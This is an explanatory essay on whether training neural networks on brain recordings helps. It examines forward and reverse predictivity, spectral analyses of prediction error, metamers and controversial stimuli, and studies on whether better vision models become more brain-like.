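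Brain recordings are more likely to be useful where people cannot answer the question themselves. A driver who brakes before noticing a danger cannot explain afterwards what triggered the reaction. Animals cannot describe their perception, and training a monkey to report similarity takes far longer than recording its brain activity while it looks at pictures. Researchers who want to copy how early visual areas encode a scene also have little choice but to use recordings, because nobody can report the activity of their own primary visual cortex (V1).

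Behaviour may contain information that people can't put into words. Response times show which decisions were difficult, and eye movements show what a person looked at before deciding. Both are cheap to collect. In the arm-control experiment, recording the monkeys' hand movements provided most of the benefit of recording their neurons.

Researchers could use a small pilot study to estimate how much a larger brain recording could add to behavioural data. Suppose the noise ceiling for a brain region is 30% of the variance. If a model trained on people's judgements, response times and eye movements predicts 25%, a brain loss can add at most the remaining 5%, and collecting thousands of hours from that region would make little sense. If the behavioural model predicts only 5%, the region responds reliably to something the behavioural data did not capture, and a larger recording might be justified.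 The estimate can't show whether the remaining variance would be useful to a network.

For larger studies, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because noisy data from many short visits makes it hard to estimate how a model's features relate to one person's brain. The Courtois NeuroMod project, which supplied more than half of TRIBE v2's training hours, takes this approach, and its participants watched around 50 hours of *Friends*.

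But watching television involves few decisions. For abilities relevant to safety, the roadmap suggests recording people while they play complex games such as *Diplomacy*, *Minecraft* or poker, which require cooperation, planning and guessing what others intend. The games would produce a complete record of behaviour alongside the brain data. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues knew of no attempt to fine-tune a network on existing brain recordings of people playing games.

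A project could also use recordings and behaviour for different purposes. The roadmap proposes combining recordings of single neurons in animals, which capture fine differences between responses, with human behaviour and brain scans, which capture how people group things more broadly. A network could first learn these broad groupings from human judgements, which are cheap to collect. Researchers could then use recordings only where the network still predicted brain responses poorly.

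## High brain scores in models that represent things differently

Forward predictivity, the usual score, measures whether a network's units contain enough information to predict neurons. They can do so even if much of the network's activity has no counterpart in the brain, so a network that scores well may still have much to learn from the brain. A high score is therefore not enough reason to reserve recordings for the responses that the network predicts poorly.

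The earlier example of four pictures shows how. One neuron responds to animals and another to dark backgrounds, and so do the model's first two units. Now suppose that the model has a third unit, which responds when a picture has both features or neither:

| Picture | Two neurons | Three model units |
|---|---|---|
| A: no animal, light background | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| B: animal, light background | (1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
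| C: no animal, dark background | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| D: animal, dark background | (1, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |

A regression that predicts the neurons can give the third unit a weight of zero, so without a penalty the forward R² is still 1. In the reverse direction, the neurons predict the first two units perfectly. But the third unit's average response is 0.5 whether or not there is an animal, and whether the background is light or dark. No weighted sum of the neurons does better than predicting 0.5 every time, so this unit's R² is zero and the average across the three units is 0.67.

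The neurons determine the third unit's response, because the unit is active exactly when they agree. A readout that could multiply the neurons' responses would predict the unit's response perfectly. A low reverse score therefore means that weighted sums of the recorded responses can't reproduce a unit's response, but the brain may still have the information in another form.

### Predicting a model's units from neurons

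Muzellec and Kar applied this test to inferior temporal (IT) cortex in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), which appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in March 2026. A conference summary, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques that viewed 1,320 pictures and told objects apart. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the pictures showed ten kinds of object, such as bears, cars and faces, against varied backgrounds. There were 45 discrimination tasks, which matches the number of possible pairs of the ten kinds. The researchers also used 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

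Models with high forward predictivity explained about half the variance in the IT responses, but they often contained units that the IT responses could not predict. The conference summary reports this kind of asymmetry in four quite different networks, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to a vision transformer.

Muzellec and Kar call the predictable units "common" and the unpredictable ones "unique". They compared the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths of the units to test whether the difference matters for behaviour. The high-scoring units better predicted how accurately both people and monkeys told the objects apart (p < 0.05). The human data came from 80 participants and were reliable (0.89 for individual pictures). The summary gives no effect size, so the advantage could be small.

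In the brain, too, the IT neurons best predicted by another monkey's neurons were better at predicting human behaviour. A simple explanation for both results would be that units and neurons that respond strongly to an object's identity should be easy to predict from other neurons and also useful for telling objects apart. The link with behaviour is therefore good evidence that common units carry relevant information, but it doesn't show that a network makes no use of its unique units.

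### Too few neurons?

One objection is that a few hundred recording sites can't represent the whole of IT. One layer of a common image network can have around 100,000 units, so the forward regression has far more predictors than the reverse one. Suppose a unit combines 1,000 unrelated signals from IT in equal parts, and each of 288 sites picks up a different one. The recordings could then explain at most 29% of the unit's variance, even though all of its signals exist in IT.

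Muzellec and Kar answer that two monkeys' neurons predicted each other equally well, although those recordings were also small samples. If having too few neurons made targets unpredictable in general, predictions between the monkeys should have suffered too.

This is a good answer for units that resemble single IT neurons, but a weaker one for units that mix many IT signals, because comparing neurons between monkeys doesn't test that case. The symmetry is also unsurprising when both samples are small, so how well the monkeys' neurons predict each other matters more than whether they do so equally well. A closer test would be to train a second copy of the network from a different random start and predict the first copy's units from 288 of the second copy's units. If those predictions were also poor, the number of predictors would explain much of the asymmetry.

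Noise also affects the two directions differently, because it is in the target in forward prediction and in the signals used to predict in reverse prediction. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) applies the usual reliability correction in both directions, dividing by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities. It then averages over neurons in one direction and over units in the other, so a layer's size doesn't directly lower its reverse score. The correction can't recover signals from unrecorded neurons.

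*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses how flexible the mapping should be. It proposes mapping between model and brain in both directions, using the kind of function that works for predicting one animal's neurons from another's. In the four-picture example, this would settle whether a readout may multiply neurons' responses. If one monkey's neurons predict another's well only when multiplication is allowed, the mapping between model and brain should be allowed to use it too.

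### Changing a network to match in both directions

Kostousov and colleagues raised reverse predictivity during training without neural data. They chose a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels. SimCLR makes two altered versions of each picture and trains the network to represent those two alike and other pictures differently. Earlier work had found that the asymmetry was especially large in such networks.

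They changed how the network spreads its activity over different components. If the components are sorted from strongest to weakest, the variance of the i-th one roughly follows a power law:

variance of component i ∝ i^(−α)

With α at 1, the tenth component has a tenth of the first one's variance. With α at 1.5, it has about a thirtieth, so a few components dominate. During training, the researchers estimated α from components 5 to 15 of one layer and penalised its distance from a chosen value:

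L = L_SimCLR + λ · |α − α_target|

They evaluated the finished networks on IT responses from 168 recording sites to 3,200 pictures, averaged over 50 showings. At the strongest setting, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. They summarised both directions with an index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

index = 2FR / (F + R)

F is forward and R is reverse predictivity. The index is low if either is low, and it rose from about 20% to 31%.

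The gain in reverse predictivity seems to have reduced forward predictivity by at least a fifth, which is more than the modest loss Kostousov and colleagues describe. In their figures, an index of about 20% with a reverse score of 12% requires a forward score of at least 44%, even allowing for rounding. An index of 31% with a reverse score of 29% requires a forward score of about 33%.

The networks also became simpler. The researchers measured effective dimensionality as (Σv)² / Σv², where each v is the share of variance in one component. Two equal components give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.22. This number fell as α rose. A network with fewer effective dimensions has less activity for the neurons to predict, so its reverse score can rise even if it learns nothing new about the brain. The four-picture example shows both the benefit and the cost:

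| Model | Forward | Reverse | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background units | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the third unit added | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Animal unit only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Removing the third unit makes the model more like the brain. Removing the background unit as well leaves the reverse score perfect, although the model has lost half of what the neurons represent.

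Bringing α closer to the brain's own value doesn't explain the gain either. Earlier research had put α at about 1 in visual cortex, but the match with IT kept improving as α rose above that. Networks whose α stayed near its original value had a lower reverse score than the network trained without the penalty, so the penalty also had side effects unrelated to α. The results come from one architecture, one layer and one set of recordings, and the experiment didn't test whether the networks recognised objects better.

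Training on several tasks may work better. In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task had higher forward but lower reverse predictivity. She cites work by Ziaee and colleagues (2025) in which training networks on several behaviourally meaningful objectives improved both measures. Animals also use the same visual system to recognise, locate and handle objects, so they may have fewer features that serve only one task.

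### How different models earn the same score

Even among models that predict the brain equally well, the predictions can rest on different features. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the error of a ridge regression into contributions from the model's components:

error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + W₃E₃ + …

W_i is the share of the neural responses' variance that lies along the model's i-th component. E_i is large if the regression has not yet learned to use that component:

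E_i = κ² / [(1 − γ)(p · s_i + κ)²]

Here p is the number of training pictures and s_i is the component's strength. The values of κ and γ depend on the model and the number of pictures but are the same for every component. If κ is 1 and we leave out the common factor 1/(1 − γ), a component with p · s_i of 9 has an E of 0.01, and one with p · s_i of 1 has an E of 0.25. The regression learns strong components first, so a model predicts well from few pictures if its strongest components line up with the neural responses.

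The sum hides where the error lies. One model might have a single contribution of 0.3 and another three contributions of 0.1, and both would have a total error of 0.3. Canatar and colleagues separate such cases with two numbers, the size R of the list of contributions and its dimension D:

error = R · √D

The first model has an R of 0.3 and a D of 1, and the second has an R of 0.17 and a D of 3. The first fails to capture one large part of the neural responses, while the second makes small errors in several parts of them, so the two models would need different training to improve.

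Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on 516 layers of 32 networks. The theory predicted the measured errors almost exactly for V4 and IT, and somewhat less well for V1 and V2. Adversarially trained networks predicted V2, V4 and IT about as well as ordinary networks, but their errors were concentrated in fewer components. Someone looking only at the size of the error would have concluded that adversarial training made no difference in these areas.

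The theory also implies that the ranking of models can depend on the number of pictures, because a regression on few pictures can't use the weaker components. But Canatar and colleagues found less variety among models with the same error than they had expected, so the networks may have more in common than the theory requires.

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, found the same lack of separation with a measure based on RSA. They compared nine networks of 8 to 201 layers with fMRI scans of 24 people viewing 62 pictures of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. They tested each network untrained and trained on ImageNet, with and without fitting to the brain data. To fit a network, they reweighted the principal components of each layer, and then the layers themselves. They scored the fitted networks on pictures and people that they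 had not used for fitting.

Trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, and fitting improved the match by another 124%. After both steps, all nine networks did equally well. Storrs and colleagues infer that the networks had learned suitable features in the wrong proportions. The fitted weights corrected those proportions for the comparison without changing the networks themselves.

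Despite this result, the nine networks may still represent some things differently. They had all trained on nearly the same photographs, and the 62 test pictures, which showed isolated objects on a grey background, leave out many situations in which the networks might differ. In language research, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* used a stricter test that kept neighbouring text together when splitting the data, and the GPT-2 family's reported advantage over other transformers and recurrent networks did not hold up consistently.

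A regression can also make up for missing units. Some regions of human visual cortex respond mainly to one category, such as faces, and so do some network units. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* reports that these units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting those regions, based on refitting the regression without them and then testing them on their own. Predicting a face region well is therefore weak evidence that a network has anything like a face region of its own.

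### Stimuli that expose the difference

Ordinary photographs can't distinguish a unit that responds to fur from a neuron that responds to whole animals, because fur and animals nearly always appear together. A picture of fur cut up and rearranged would activate the unit but might not activate the neuron.

A model metamer is an image that makes a layer of a network respond almost exactly as it does to a natural image, although the two may look quite different. To make one, a researcher can start from noise and adjust the pixels until the layer's activity matches its response to, say, a photograph of a dog. Feather and colleagues showed in 2023 that such images can be unrecognisable to people, which means the network has discarded differences that human vision preserves. Canatar and colleagues list metamers among the tests that can distinguish models with similar neural predictions.

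Another approach is to choose images on which two models disagree. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* summarises a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte that recommends such "controversial" stimuli for deciding between models. If one model predicts a strong response to the rearranged fur and the other a weak one, a few recordings of responses to that image could be more informative than responses to thousands of photographs on which both models agree.

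The same images would make a better training set, because a brain loss can correct a network only where the network's response differs from the recording. Most experiments have recorded responses to pictures chosen in advance, and a good network already predicts many of those responses well.

### When the score becomes the target

Each weakness of a score as a test also affects training that uses the score as a loss. An unpenalised regression loss would not push the network to remove the third unit in the example, because forward prediction is already perfect. The network could also achieve a low brain loss with a few units while its classifier continued to rely on the rest. If adversarial attacks work mainly through those other units, a higher brain score would not make the network more robust.

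Researchers could remove the units that brain recordings predict poorly (those with low reverse predictivity) from a brain-trained network, then test how well it still classifies pictures. If accuracy collapsed, that would mean the network still depends on features the recordings can't account for.

Losses that compare whole representations do change when units are added, but only in proportion to the variance of those units. Suppose the animal and background units match the neurons exactly, so CKA is 1. Adding a third unit with the same variance lowers it to 0.82. In the stretched version, where the animal unit has nine times the variance of the others, adding the third unit lowers CKA only from 0.781 to 0.776. Training would then mostly reduce the stretching and hardly change the third unit, which has no counterpart in the brain.

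Adding a reverse term to the loss would help with this, but a network can lower that term by discarding information, as the example with only an animal unit shows. This is a practical concern because reverse scores more than doubled without any brain data in the experiment by Kostousov and colleagues. A study that trains for a match in both directions would need a control network with the same effective dimensionality but no neural data. If the control reached the same index, the recordings had contributed nothing to that score.

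Digital twins have a related problem because they are trained only to predict neural responses. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* examines the internal stages of the mouse twin built by Wang and colleagues. It argues that the correlation between predicted and recorded responses doesn't measure how much those responses leave ambiguous about the input, and that researchers need to study these stages before relying on such a network with unfamiliar data.

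A better match also stops being useful at some point. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model pass when its internal activity matches one individual's brain activity as closely as another individual's would. A loss that pushes a network beyond that point may fit it to one animal's peculiarities.

### Whether better models become brain-like without help

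If ordinary progress in AI brought networks closer to the brain, developers would have little reason to pay for brain recordings. The "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh and colleagues, 2024) predicts at least that networks become more alike as they grow, whatever their design. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) investigated what such networks have in common and whether the brain shares it.

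For each of 162 vision models, they calculated how similar the model's representations are for every pair of images in a set of 22,248 object photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. One dimension might have high values for food, and another for images with a certain texture. They paired each dimension with one in every other model. A dimension's universality score is the average of how well its pairs match, after correcting for chance, so a dimension that reappears in many models gets a high score.

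The highest score was 0.54, against a ceiling of about 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model. Human raters found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly concerned kinds of object. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted recordings from macaque IT better (r = 0.74). The researchers then used half of a model's dimensions at a time to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Predictions from the more universal half were right 42% of the time and those from the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

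This is good evidence that models and primate brains share features that nobody copied from one to the other. But the shared part is limited, since dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarities as universal ones did. This fits Muzellec and Kar's finding that many units have no counterpart in IT. Universality was also unrelated to a model's size (r = 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (r = −0.04), so this study gives no reason to expect larger or more accurate models to share more with the brain.

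Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that as models become more accurate at classifying images, their match to biological vision can get worse. On Brain-Score, the best predictions of IT improved until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained around half the neural variance, and then declined. The trend also reversed in the monkey recordings from Linsley's 2023 study and in a comparison with players' ClickMe markings.

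Among hundreds of models from a standard library, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people did, and four were more accurate. One of these four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. In the comparison with human markings, more accurate models relied more on background textures and even on text in the picture. Kar expects the gap between models and primate brains to keep widening unless researchers correct it.

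It is less certain that the decline is a general rule as models improve. Brain-Score's IT test uses a forward regression, so it can miss some changes and exaggerate others. The trends follow the best-matching models at each level of accuracy, and the models in the analysis are several years old as of late 2026. Mahner and colleagues found no relation with accuracy, rather than a negative one, but they measured something different and only in the second-to-last layer. Both studies still contradict the idea that scaling alone will make image models steadily more brain-like.

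If models already share their most meaningful features with the brain, recordings aren't needed to teach those features and would mainly serve to strengthen them relative to the models' other features. But Mahner and colleagues identified the shared features by comparing models with one another, without brain data, and developers could try to strengthen them in the same way. Further training on human similarity judgements also raised universality in eight of nine models and improved their predictions of IT and of human behaviour.

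If models are becoming less like the brain, reversing that requires some outside source of information. The neural harmonizer's use of ClickMe markings showed that this information doesn't have to come from brain recordings. Linsley, Feng and Serre propose going further by training models on experience more like an animal's, such as moving through a changing three-dimensional world.

The case for training on brain recordings would be strongest if they revealed a feature that human brains share but that models lack and people's behaviour doesn't reveal. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) describes a way to find candidates with fMRI. The researchers first identify the dimensions of a person's brain responses that recur when the person sees the same pictures again. They then test which of those dimensions can be predicted from other people's brains and which from a model. They found that a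 model can have high overall accuracy and still fail to match the brain on some dimensions. A dimension that other brains predict and models don't would be a far more specific training target than the whole recording.
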